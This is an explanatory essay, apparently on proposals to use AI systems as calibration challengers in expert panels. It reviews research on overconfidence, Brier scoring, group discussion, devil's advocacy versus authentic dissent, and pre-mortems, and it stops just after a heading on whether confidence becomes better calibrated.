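# AI systems as calibration challengers in overconfident expert groups

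## What is a calibration challenger, and why might a group of experts need one?

A calibration challenger is a human or AI participant in a group's deliberations whose task is to test whether the group's stated confidence is justified by the evidence and by its past record. Medical boards, intelligence offices and forecasting committees state how certain they are of most of their conclusions, in numbers ("90% likely") or in words ("almost certain"), and other people act on those judgments. The challenger's job is narrower than arguing that the group is wrong, because a challenger may accept a panel's conclusion and still object that the panel should be 70% confident in it, not 90%.

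A calibration challenger overlaps with older roles. A devil's advocate argues against the group's preferred view, whatever the advocate privately thinks, and a red team is a separate unit that attacks an organisation's plan, analysis or defences. Both usually target the conclusion, and any change in the group's confidence is a side effect. An AI system looks like a plausible candidate for the narrower job of challenging that confidence, if only because it has no career in the organisation to protect. But a group needs such a challenger only if its confidence exceeds its accuracy, and the evidence for that is more mixed than the familiar picture of the overconfident committee suggests.

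### Scoring confidence

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of the claims that a well-calibrated panel makes with 70% confidence, 70% come true. A single claim can't show whether a panel is well calibrated. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of national security officials, uses the example of a general who puts the chance of winning a battle at 70% and then loses. The general may have judged badly or had bad luck, and only a large number of such forecasts can distinguish the two explanations.

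Overconfidence means stating more certainty than one's accuracy supports. Psychologists have used the word for three different things, which *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes that five of ten quiz answers were right when only three were. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high against others, as when a student thinks she got the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. For example, when people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, the range is typically too narrow. Such ranges contain the true answer less than half the time. When a panel puts a probability on its chosen answer to a two-way question, overestimation and overprecision are the same, because being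 too sure of the answer also means overrating one's score. Moore and Healy also found that people overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, so a challenger who always argues for lower confidence will sometimes be arguing for a change in the wrong direction.

The usual measure for probabilities is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

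Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of claims, pᵢ is the probability the panel gave to claim i, and oᵢ is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means the panel was certain and correct about every claim.

Suppose a panel gives 90% to each of 20 claims, and 14 come true. Each true claim adds a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81 = 5.0, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.25. If the panel had said 70% for every claim, the total would have been 14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49 = 4.2 and the score 0.21. If a challenger instead persuades the panel to lower every estimate to 50%, each claim adds 0.25 whether or not it comes true. The score is then 0.25 again, because the panel is now as underconfident as it was overconfident.

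The algebra is short. When a panel gives the same probability p to every claim and 70% of them come true, its score is 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². The 0.21 remains even with perfect calibration. The squared term is the penalty for miscalibration, and it grows equally fast in both directions, so doubt helps only in the right amount. (Twenty claims are not many, admittedly. A panel whose 90% claims really do come true nine times in ten would still get 14 or fewer right about 1% of the time, and more often if the claims stand or fall together, as claims about one war or one drug tend to.)

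Calibration alone is not very useful either. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, give the example of a weather forecaster who says there is a 50% chance of rain every morning in a place where it rains every second day. That forecaster is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. The forecasts lack resolution, which is how well probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. Suppose a challenger shows the 20-claim panel that it has solid evidence for ten of its claims and very little for the other ten. The panel keeps the solid ten at 90%, and nine come true; it drops the rest to 50%, and five come true. The panel is now calibrated at both levels, and its Brier score is 0.17, well below the 0.21 that a flat cut to 70% would have produced. A challenger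 who can identify the particular claims that deserve less confidence is therefore more useful than one who recommends humility in general.

### How overconfident are experts?

The panel's figures are plausible. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran a long-term study of political experts' forecasts, told the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton that when those experts were 90% confident of an event, it happened about 70% of the time.

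The 1,894 military officers and civilian officials in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* did worse. They came from more than forty NATO allies and partners and were attending one of four defence colleges. Each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements about military, economic and political affairs were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements to which they gave 90% were true 57% of the time, and statements to which they gave 10% were true 32% of the time. All nineteen cohorts were overconfident, and according to the paper, 96% of the participants would have scored better if they had been less certain in every judgment. A challenger who persuaded them to lower their 90% estimates to 50% would have achieved nearly all the possible improvement on those answers, because 57% is so close to 50%. But the right amount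 of doubt depends on how much the experts know, so the challenger has to find that out.

These officials answered alone and quickly, on a survey with nothing at stake beyond feedback on their own biases. The same article reviews three earlier studies of forecasts that intelligence offices made as part of their real work, and the results differ. David Mandel and Alan Barnes examined 1,514 forecasts from the Middle East division of Canada's intelligence secretariat and found systematic underconfidence. Nicholas Miller looked at 199 judgments on nuclear proliferation in US National Intelligence Estimates and found that the early ones were quite overconfident and the later ones were better. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found overconfidence in some areas and underconfidence in others across 99 American forecasts. Perhaps professional caution, which some scholars suspect causes underconfidence,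 had already lowered the Canadian office's confidence, as a challenger would, but too far. Whatever the reason, pressing that division to express more doubt would have made its forecasts worse.

### Why discussion can raise confidence faster than accuracy

A group is justified in growing more confident when its members agree, provided that they reached their views separately. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) sets out the rule for combining independent opinions, which is to convert each probability to odds and multiply them. If three physicians are each 70% sure of a diagnosis, based on separate evidence, each has odds of 7 to 3, and the combined odds are 343 to 27, or about 93%. But if all three formed their opinion by reading the same X-ray, their agreement may contain no more information than a single reading, in which case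 the right figure is still 70%. A group that treated the shared X-ray as separate evidence would then be 23 percentage points too confident. Discussion makes this mistake more likely, because once people have talked, their opinions are no longer independent and their errors no longer cancel out.

Groups make this worse by spending their time on facts that everybody already has, and hearing such a fact again can feel like confirmation. Researchers study the problem with the hidden profile, a group task in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. For example, candidate A might have six strengths and candidate B four. All three members of a committee know B's four strengths, but each knows only two of A's, with no overlap. Every member therefore arrives preferring B, but if they shared everything they knew, they would choose A. Hastie (2016) treats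 the task as a thought experiment in favour of deliberation, since averaging the members' votes could never find A and only an exchange of facts could. In practice the exchange mostly fails. Collins's *Group deliberation*, a teaching text on decision making, recounts an experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus in which groups chose a student government president. When every member had all the information, groups picked the best candidate 83% of the time. When the experimenters divided the facts so that each member's share favoured an inferior candidate, groups rarely found the best one, although together they still had all the facts they needed. Because such a committee is unanimous, its members see no sign that 90% confidence is too high.

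People in a group often cannot tell who knows most, and *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) cites evidence that they rely instead on poor signs of expertise, such as confidence and talkativeness. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?* (2012), Koriat paired people who never met and took the more confident person's answer to each question. On most material, this worked as well as real discussion had in an earlier study. On questions that most people got wrong, it did worse than the better member alone, because people were more confident in common answers, whether or not those answers were accurate. When a misconception is widespread, a member who is right is therefore likely to sound less sure than those who are wrong.

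That member may also say nothing. People stay quiet out of concern for their standing, and they withhold facts that count against the outcome they want. Collins mentions research on more than 500 mock jury trials in which the experimenters never observed a juror volunteering such a fact. Like-mindedness adds to the problem. Collins also describes work by Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues in which the more members had chosen the same option before a discussion, the more strongly the group preferred to read information supporting it.

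In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis combined several of these mechanisms into a theory he called groupthink. From case histories of fiascos such as the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, he argued that close-knit, insulated groups with a directive leader come to value agreement over scrutiny. Members censor their own doubts, take silence as agreement and shield one another from bad news. The idea fits many disasters, perhaps too easily. Ramon Aldag and Sally Fuller, whose critique Collins summarises, argued that the full model has almost no direct empirical support. Roderick Kramer re-examined the case histories in 1998 and concluded that Presidents Kennedy and Johnson had sought more outside advice than Janis believed. The separate mechanisms have held up better than the full model, which the case for calibration challengers does not need.

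A calibration challenger can help only if the group uses it. Sunstein, in the *New York University Law Review*, quotes a finding that intelligence agencies presumed so strongly that Iraq had programmes for weapons of mass destruction that they did not use their formal tools for testing assumptions, such as red teams and devil's advocacy. The most certain groups may therefore be the least likely to use a challenger if they have to ask for one.

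### What happens to confidence when groups talk

Janet Sniezek and Rebecca Henry ran one of the early experiments in 1989. According to Allwood, Granhag and Strömwall's *Effects of dyadic work organization on realism in confidence judgments*, participants estimated how many Americans die each year from each of 15 causes, alone and in groups of three, and gave a range that they were 99% sure contained the figure. The groups were more accurate and gave narrower ranges. They also showed overplacement, with 98% of participants ranking their group's judgments in the top half of all groups. It is less clear whether the groups were more overprecise, meaning that their confidence rose more than their accuracy. Collins interprets the result as showing that groups were about as overprecise as individuals despite being more accurate, while Allwood and colleagues point out that nobody computed calibration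 measures.

Sniezek reports in *Group decision making* that some of these groups settled on answers outside the range of their members' individual estimates instead of averaging them. For example, three members who had estimated 300, 500 and 650 deaths might agree on 200. This often brought large gains in accuracy, but sometimes it left the group far less accurate than its average member.

The best evidence that working together can raise confidence more than accuracy comes from *Collective decision making reduces metacognitive control and increases error rates* (Blanchard, Jackson and Kleitman, 2020). In the study, 116 psychology undergraduates took a general-knowledge test, first alone and then in pairs. For each answer, they rated their confidence and decided whether to bet $10 on it. In pairs, the students were more confident and also needed less confidence before they would bet. They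 bet more often and lost a higher share of their bets, which shows unearned confidence leading to bad decisions. Students who were overconfident alone became even more so in pairs. The pairs always answered second, so repetition alone could have raised their confidence, but control studies that Allwood and colleagues review found no effect from asking individuals to rate their confidence twice.

Other experiments with pairs had different results. In one that Allwood and colleagues review, pairs were more confident than individuals but no more accurate and no worse calibrated. In another, overconfidence fell when people who had already answered alone then answered as a pair. In a third, which used questions about a short film, pairs whose members first answered individually were better calibrated than pairs who worked together from the start. This suggested that letting people think alone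 first might be a simple remedy. Allwood and colleagues then tested versions of it on 120 undergraduates with 80 general-knowledge questions, but the preparatory work did not reliably improve the pairs' final judgments. When partners agreed on an answer and then rated their confidence separately, overconfidence increased.

Silver, Mellers and Tetlock (2021), in *Wise teamwork*, studied when discussion helps and when it hurts. Their two laboratory studies covered 969 face-to-face discussions in 211 teams, on questions such as geographic distances, historical dates and stock prices. Participants each entered a private estimate and a confidence rating, talked for a few minutes, and then entered a new estimate. They did not have to agree, and they nearly always expected the discussion to help. Silver told Knowledge at Wharton that discussion raised groups' confidence about 90% of the time but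 improved their answers only about 55% to 60% of the time. Answers tended to improve when the more accurate members were also the more confident ones before the discussion, because groups tended to follow their most confident member.

Silver and colleagues call this property collective calibration, but the name can mislead. It measures how confidence is distributed among members, not whether the overall level is right, so it is closer to resolution than to calibration as defined above. A challenger who lowered everyone's confidence by ten points would not change it. To improve it, the challenger would have to make confident but ignorant members less sure, or hesitant experts more sure. The role therefore includes raising some members' confidence as well as questioning others'.

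However, there is a good deal of evidence that talking makes groups more accurate, and not always more confident. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, 2014) reports an experiment in which University of Pennsylvania undergraduates answered 16 estimation questions twice, with 92 to 96 people in each of three conditions. People who worked alone both times improved on none of the questions. People who spent 90 seconds between rounds in an online chat with a group of eight to ten, sharing estimates and reasons, improved on 75% of them. Confidence did not rise systematically. It rose on half the questions when the experimenters paid members for their own accuracy, and on only two of the 16 when they paid for the group's. An earlier experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues had suggested that social influence raises confidence without improving accuracy,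 but Gürçay and colleagues reanalysed its data with their own measure and found that accuracy had improved there too. Still, the groups' final estimates did not beat the best first estimate among their members on any question in any group condition, so the groups were not making full use of what their members knew.

A live experiment with a crowd of more than 5,000 people supports the same conclusion. Stafford reports in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* that the final analysis covered 1,400 of them, in 280 groups of five who discussed each question for about a minute. Averaging the answers of four groups gave a better estimate than averaging those of all 1,400 individuals. The gain did not extend to questions the groups had not discussed, according to WBGO (2018), so it came from the discussion itself and not from a general warm-up effect.

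Groups can even be less confident than they should be. Meyen and colleagues showed each member of seven three-student groups a different rapid sequence of coloured disks, had each judge alone which of two coins had produced it, and then let the three confer. Because the sequences were separate, the correct group confidence could be calculated. The groups' decisions were as accurate as those of the optimal rule applied to their members' own ratings, but the groups were less confident in them than the rule justified. The sample is small, but the result fits the X-ray argument, since the students gave too little weight to agreement when their evidence was independent.

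None of these discussion groups consisted of experts. The laboratory studies mostly used students. The closest to a professional setting was the forecasting tournament that Moore, Swift and colleagues analysed, in which 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 geopolitical questions over three years. Of these volunteers, 26% had doctorates, but the organisers had not selected them for expertise in the questions, and their self-rated expertise had little relation to their calibration. The organisers randomly assigned them to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training in probability.

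| Condition | Average confidence | Forecasts correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Teams were a little more confident than individuals, but their accuracy rose by more, so overconfidence fell from 4.3 to 2.8 points. That drop is too small to be statistically reliable by itself. Mellers and colleagues (2014), working with data from the same project, found that teamwork improved both calibration and resolution. These teams had unusual advantages. They never met, they did not have to reach a consensus, and they saw their Brier scores regularly. The organisers also encouraged them to challenge one another with arguments and evidence, so every member did part of a challenger's job. Moore and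 colleagues still found that forecasts made with complete certainty came true only 84% of the time.

Discussion usually makes people more confident. It often makes them more accurate too, but whether accuracy keeps up with confidence seems to depend on how members share information and whom they follow. The officials' survey found that experts were badly overconfident, but it did not study them in groups, and the group experiments did not use experts. It is reasonable to guess that discussion makes expert panels overconfident, but none of these studies tested that, so a challenger would do well to check the panel's record before acting on the guess.

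### What a challenge can lead to

Being right about a panel's overconfidence achieves nothing if the panel does not move. Researchers on advice measure movement with the weight of advice, the share of the distance from one's first estimate to the adviser's estimate that one moves:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

A panel that starts at 90%, hears a challenger argue for 70% and settles on 85% has moved 5 of the 20 points toward the challenger's estimate, giving the advice a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means the panel ignored the advice, and 1 means it adopted the advice fully. Gürçay and colleagues modelled their chat groups in a similar way. In their model, a member of a ten-person group who believes that seven of the others will do worse moves 30% of the way toward the group's median, and one who believes that only two will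 do worse moves 80% of the way. A low weight is appropriate for members with the best first estimates, and on 75% of the questions they did move less than their colleagues. It is a problem when it comes from what Gürçay and colleagues call egocentric discounting, the habit of favouring one's own judgment regardless of how much one knows.

A challenge may improve calibration in the 20-claim panel. The panel's confidence falls from 90% to about 70%, and its Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.21, or to 0.17 if it also learns which ten claims were the weak ones. The challenge may instead produce too much doubt. If confidence falls to 50%, the benefit is gone, and at 40% the score is 0.30, which is worse than with no challenge. This outcome is easy to miss because a more cautious panel looks wiser. The challenge may also have no effect, with the weight of advice near zero and confidence still at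 90%.

The remaining possibility is co-option, in which the challenger comes to repeat or legitimise the view it should have tested. It might give in to the panel's arguments, or raise objections so mild that the panel enjoys answering them. Either way, the panel can now tell itself and others that its conclusion has survived a challenge. Silver and Mellers suspect that something similar happens in ordinary discussion. They told Knowledge at Wharton that people who feel they have done their due diligence grow more confident whether or not their answer has improved. If the 20-claim panel comes out of such a session at 95% confidence, its Brier score is 0.27, and anyone who relies on its conclusions has been given an extra reason to trust them.

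## Does appointing a devil's advocate improve group judgment?

Researchers have compared challengers who object because their role requires it with authentic dissenters, who believe their own objections. The Catholic Church has used both. In 1587 it created the role of devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by arguing that the candidate's miracles were fraudulent. It dropped the traditional post in 1983, but when it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited Christopher Hitchens, a journalist who had already called her a fraud, to argue against her. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

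In a modern organisation, one member of a group acts as devil's advocate by looking for flaws in the group's preferred plan or conclusion. The group answers the criticisms and then keeps, changes or drops the plan. Dialectical inquiry, which researchers have studied since a 1969 paper by Richard Mason, also requires the challenger to argue for a different plan. Richard Cosier called this requirement the fundamental difference between the two methods and suggested that groups might get the same benefits without it.

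Suppose a hospital panel is 90% sure that an infection is causing a patient's fever. A devil's advocate might point out that two blood cultures found no bacteria. In dialectical inquiry, the challenger would also have to propose another diagnosis, perhaps an autoimmune disease, and a treatment for it. The panel could then shift some of its confidence from infection to the other diagnosis. But if that diagnosis is weak, the panel may easily refute it and become even surer that the cause is an infection.

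### Devil's advocates against no challenge at all

Groups that use either method usually do better than groups that face no challenge. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people who had faced a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who had not. In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared both methods with a consensus approach, in which members talk until they agree, and found that both led to better strategic decisions. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, attributed the advantage to better use of members' abilities. Groups using either method produced better recommendations and assumptions than their average member did. That is a fairly weak test, since a group can pass it and still do worse than its best member.

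*Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports a laboratory experiment with groups that met face to face or by computer. Some had a devil's advocate, some used dialectical inquiry, and some worked from expert advice that nobody opposed. The groups with a devil's advocate considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than the other groups.

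A devil's advocate can also help a group find facts that its members hold separately. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, gave each team member a clue that the team needed to identify the best option. Teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed the problem freely. They also had more affective conflict (personal friction rather than disagreement about the task), which Waddell and colleagues warn could make a good decision harder to carry out. They recommend the technique only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking. De Dreu and Weingart likewise note that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict intensifies. A panel that badly needs a challenger may therefore handle the challenge poorly.

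After half a century, researchers still have not settled whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies and found that the experiments favoured devil's advocacy, while case and field studies in organisations supported dialectical inquiry. The participants also differed, as most of the experiments used students and the field studies used practising managers. Leadership played a part in the field studies but not in the experiments.

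Experiments have produced conflicting results. *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) describes two that used a business simulation, with final-year students and experienced managers as players. Dialectical inquiry left the players' companies better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and participants were more satisfied with it. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to plan. In the 1986 comparison, by contrast, dialectical inquiry had produced the better assumptions.

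Reviewers disagree about how good the evidence is. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) cite Schwenk's review and Katzenstein's 1996 review to support the claim that these techniques improve group decisions. In *Improving deliberation*, Collins cites the same Katzenstein review for the view that the research on devil's advocates is mixed.

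### Devil's advocates against authentic dissenters

Nemeth doubted that a group could get the benefits of dissent by asking someone to act it out. She tested this in two experiments that kept the arguments the same, so any difference had to come from what the group believed about the person making them.

She began the first in 1998 with three graduate students at Berkeley. Groups of four tried to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case. They sat behind partitions and communicated only by computer, so the experimenters could write the messages in advance. Participants chose from eight bands of compensation, from "$1 to $75,000" to "over $525,000", and all of them started below $150,000. Each participant then learned that two of the others agreed with them. In one condition, the remaining member agreed too. In another, that member argued for high compensation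 as a sincere opinion. In another, that member made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent generally had the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and they considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their own first position than the authentic-dissent participants did. Psychologists call this bolstering. To Nemeth, people seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

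Bolstering would be a serious problem for a calibration challenger, because a panel that spends the session thinking of reasons it is right will probably leave more confident. The experiment does not quite show this, because its evidence was a list of thoughts. A compensation award also has no correct value, so nobody could say whether any added confidence would have been a mistake.

The second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured participants' solutions to a management problem. Groups of four discussed the problem on computer screens for eight rounds. One member, an accomplice of the experimenters, typed the same prepared comments in every condition. In one condition, she appeared to be an authentic dissenter. In the other three, she was a devil's advocate, and the group either did not know her real opinion, knew that she disagreed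 with the case she was making, or knew that she believed it. Participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

Only authentic dissent led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. What the group knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion made no difference on any measure. In the third version, the group knew that she believed her case, just as it did with the authentic dissenter, and she used the same words. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked her to play the part, and this was enough to remove the benefit.

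The authentic dissenter was also typing from a script. The experiment therefore varied the group's belief about the dissenter's sincerity, and that belief could be mistaken.

In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) tested real disagreement as well as devil's advocacy. They asked 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations which option they preferred, then formed groups of three. In some groups all three members preferred the same option, and in others one member disagreed with the other two. Half of the conditions included a devil's advocate. The researchers then examined whether the groups sought information that supported their favoured option over information that counted against it.

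Mixed groups were less prone to this bias, and a real dissenter prevented it more effectively than an appointed devil's advocate. Confidence helped to explain the results, presumably because members who feel sure see little reason to look for contrary evidence. This may be the most useful finding in the literature for the question of calibration, because it connects dissent to confidence and confidence to what a group does next. The participants were also working people rather than students. But the 201 participants made only 67 groups, or about 17 for each of the four combinations if the researchers divided them evenly.

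The two kinds of dissent may also work together. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009) examined the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or invest more in it. Groups of three made a series of decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. Some groups agreed at the start and others did not, and some of each had a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in the groups that had both an initial disagreement and a devil's advocate. An advocate may help a real minority be heard, perhaps because the role makes objection a normal part of the meeting. This is discouraging for a panel whose members all agree at 90%, because it has no minority to help.

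### Why the studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies used different comparisons. Schwenk's review compared having a devil's advocate with having none, and found that having one was better. Nemeth compared devil's advocates with sincere dissenters, and found that the devil's advocates were less effective. The first comparison matters to an organisation with no dissenters, even if the second is more interesting.

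Decision quality also needs to be measured, because more solutions, a more balanced list of thoughts or a wider search for information do not necessarily lead to a better decision. *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) tested two training exercises that increased the amount of information groups discussed and made them less biased towards their members' first preferences, but did not change the quality of their decisions. In the same experiment, differences in members' initial preferences improved decisions but made the exchange of information more biased, so a researcher who had recorded only the discussions would have wrongly ranked the training higher.

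The escalation study shows that group composition also affects the result, but composition is hard to separate from ability, because three people who all prefer different options are more likely to include one who is right. In an earlier hidden-profile study by Felix Brodbeck and colleagues, none of the groups that started in agreement found the best option, compared with 5% of those with a lone dissenter and 50% of those whose members all disagreed. But there were only three options, so every group whose members all disagreed included someone who had preferred the best one from the start.

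The 2006 study by Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's team solved this with a fourth option. They gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with one best candidate and three equally attractive inferior ones, so that all three members could disagree and all be wrong. Groups that began in agreement on an inferior candidate hardly ever found the best one. Groups that began with disagreement did so significantly more often, even when nobody had preferred the best candidate, and more often still when somebody had. One dissenter was as useful as complete disagreement. The benefit came mainly from more intense discussion and to a lesser extent from less biased discussion. (Stasser and Titus had failed to find any such benefit in their student-president experiment, where 12% of groups with two opposing factions chose the best candidate, against 24% of groups that started out in agreement.)

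A dissenter can therefore be wrong and still useful, provided the group has facts it has not yet discussed. This may also explain why a devil's advocate helped in the study by Waddell and colleagues but not in Nemeth's experiments. Members of Waddell's teams held different clues, and an advocate who made them argue could bring those clues out. Nemeth's participants read a fixed script, so the advocate could not draw out anything new. If so, an advocate in a panel that has already shared its information will achieve little without new facts, or at least an argument the others have not thought of. Even in a hidden profile, Waddell and colleagues expect a smaller benefit when the facts that members share point more strongly to the wrong answer.

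Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's team point out that the successes might come from the structure that devil's advocacy gives a discussion, rather than from having an opponent. A group that has to list its assumptions and answer objections one by one might improve even if the objections were poor.

None of this research directly tests whether a devil's advocate improves calibration. Of the ten studies of devil's advocates described so far, seven judged the quality of decisions, plans or solutions, one examined the search for information, and the other two counted thoughts and measured escalation. Schwenk and Cosier (1980), in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*, came closer by measuring how well people made predictions, but someone can predict well and still misjudge how reliable the predictions are. The nearest evidence on confidence concerns real disagreement.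 In 1992 work cited by Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck's team, Janet Sniezek found less overconfidence in groups whose members had disagreed before the discussion than in groups whose members had all agreed. It would be optimistic to assume that an assigned advocate has the same effect, because assigned and authentic dissent have often produced different results.

### Perceived sincerity or better arguments

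Nemeth believes that people respond to conviction. In Schlitz's interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she says that the dissenter's different belief matters, not the information in the dissenter's case. Someone who keeps defending an unpopular view makes the others consider that they may be wrong. Someone playing a part does not have this effect, and the others have no reason to try to change that person's mind.

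A group has good reason to treat assigned dissent differently from sincere dissent. Suppose two physicians, each with separate evidence, are both 70% sure of a diagnosis. Multiplying their odds gives 49 to 9, or about 84%. If a third physician, also with separate evidence, is 70% sure that the diagnosis is wrong, the combined odds fall to 7 to 3, or 70%. But if the chair had asked the third physician to object, she would have done so whatever her evidence showed. Her objection alone would then be no reason to move from 84%, although any new fact or argument she offered might be.

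This reasoning does not explain everything Nemeth found. When the group knew that the devil's advocate believed her case, her opinion was as informative as an authentic dissenter's, yet it had no effect. Her belief cannot be the whole explanation either, despite what Nemeth told Schlitz. Perhaps people treat whatever an appointed advocate says as part of an exercise, or perhaps they are moved by someone who objects without being asked.

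The other explanation is that devil's advocates tend to argue badly. *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, says that an assigned advocate has little to gain from pressing the case and often fails to do so vigorously. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research that people struggle to argue for things they do not believe, and that colleagues may dislike or isolate them for trying. This is one reason researchers have begun to give the role to AI systems. Nemeth's experiments could not detect this problem, because the script gave every challenger equally good arguments. They show that the assignment can matter by itself, but not how much it contributes to failures in real meetings, where the quality of the arguments also varies.

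One of Nemeth's examples supports the second explanation. She told Schlitz about Finchwood Capital, an investment firm that requires a memo against each investment after it has decided to buy. The memo's writer spends several days on the case against the purchase and then has to answer questions about it. Nemeth calls this about as close to authentic dissent as a firm can get without a dissenter. Yet everyone knows the writer was assigned to argue against the purchase. Nemeth gives no figures on the firm's returns, but if the memo works, effort and detail must make up for at least some of the missing sincerity.

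The two explanations differ on how well a challenger will do when everyone knows it was assigned. If perceived sincerity matters most, better arguments will help only a little, and a forceful case may even produce more bolstering. Judging by Nemeth's third version, announcing that the challenger believes its case will not help either, so the organisation would do better to find someone who already disagrees. If the quality of the argument matters most, an assigned challenger can succeed when it has enough time, access to facts that the panel lacks and some reason to press its case. Researchers could test this by varying both whether the challenger is assigned and how strong its arguments are, then asking the group for probabilities on questions with known answers.

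A calibration challenger might avoid part of the problem. The experimenters assigned their devil's advocates a position, so the group knew in advance what they would conclude. A calibration challenger could find that the panel's 90% was justified, so the panel would have some reason to treat its objections as evidence. We cannot tell from these experiments whether people would do so or would discount the objections, as they did those of Nemeth's sincere but appointed advocate, because none of the challengers was free to agree with the group.

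## Do pre-mortems and lists of counter-reasons reduce overconfidence?

In a pre-mortem, a team assumes that its plan has failed, and every member writes down reasons why. Nobody has to argue alone against the group, as a devil's advocate does. People working alone can do something similar by listing reasons why their answer might be wrong. Both techniques usually make people less confident, but that is an improvement only if they were overconfident to begin with, and most studies of pre-mortems did not test whether they were.

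### How a pre-mortem works

The method comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a meeting that takes place after a team has heard the plan and before it starts work:

1. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
2. For a few minutes, members separately write down every reason for the failure they can think of, especially reasons they would normally consider impolitic to mention.
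3. Each member in turn, beginning with the project manager, reads out one reason, until the team has recorded them all.
4. The project manager later goes through the list and looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

Klein's main argument is that a pre-mortem makes doubt safe to voice. A person who predicts failure in an ordinary meeting is opposing colleagues who want to go ahead. In a pre-mortem, the leader has already declared the failure, so a member who explains it well looks clever rather than disloyal. Klein describes a team building software for military planners of air campaigns. One member, who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting, pointed out in the pre-mortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. Each side held a fact that the other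 needed, as in a hidden profile.

The other argument is that assuming failure makes its causes easier to imagine. In a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Klein describes this as a 30% improvement in people's ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes, but Collins points out in *The premortem* that the experimenters counted the reasons without scoring their quality. A team that lists 13 reasons instead of 10 may have added three bad ones. Mitchell and her colleagues also found that treating the event as certain mattered more than whether it lay in the past or the future. If so, the leader's announcement that the project has failed is useful because it presents the failure as certain.

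A 2016 experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, provides better evidence on quality. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo, either by brainstorming or by doing a pre-mortem. Senior faculty members rated the results blind. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were better at spotting the serious problems that the people running the real project had missed.

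Brainstorming is a fairly weak baseline, though. In another comparison, 72 people evaluated their group's plan for an engineering task, either with a pre-mortem or by imagining the worst case, and the two methods produced about the same number of reasons and solutions. When 82 people judged a complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem did produce more reasons. The pre-mortem's advantage over other ways of being pessimistic is therefore uncertain.

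### Confidence falls, but is it better calibrated?

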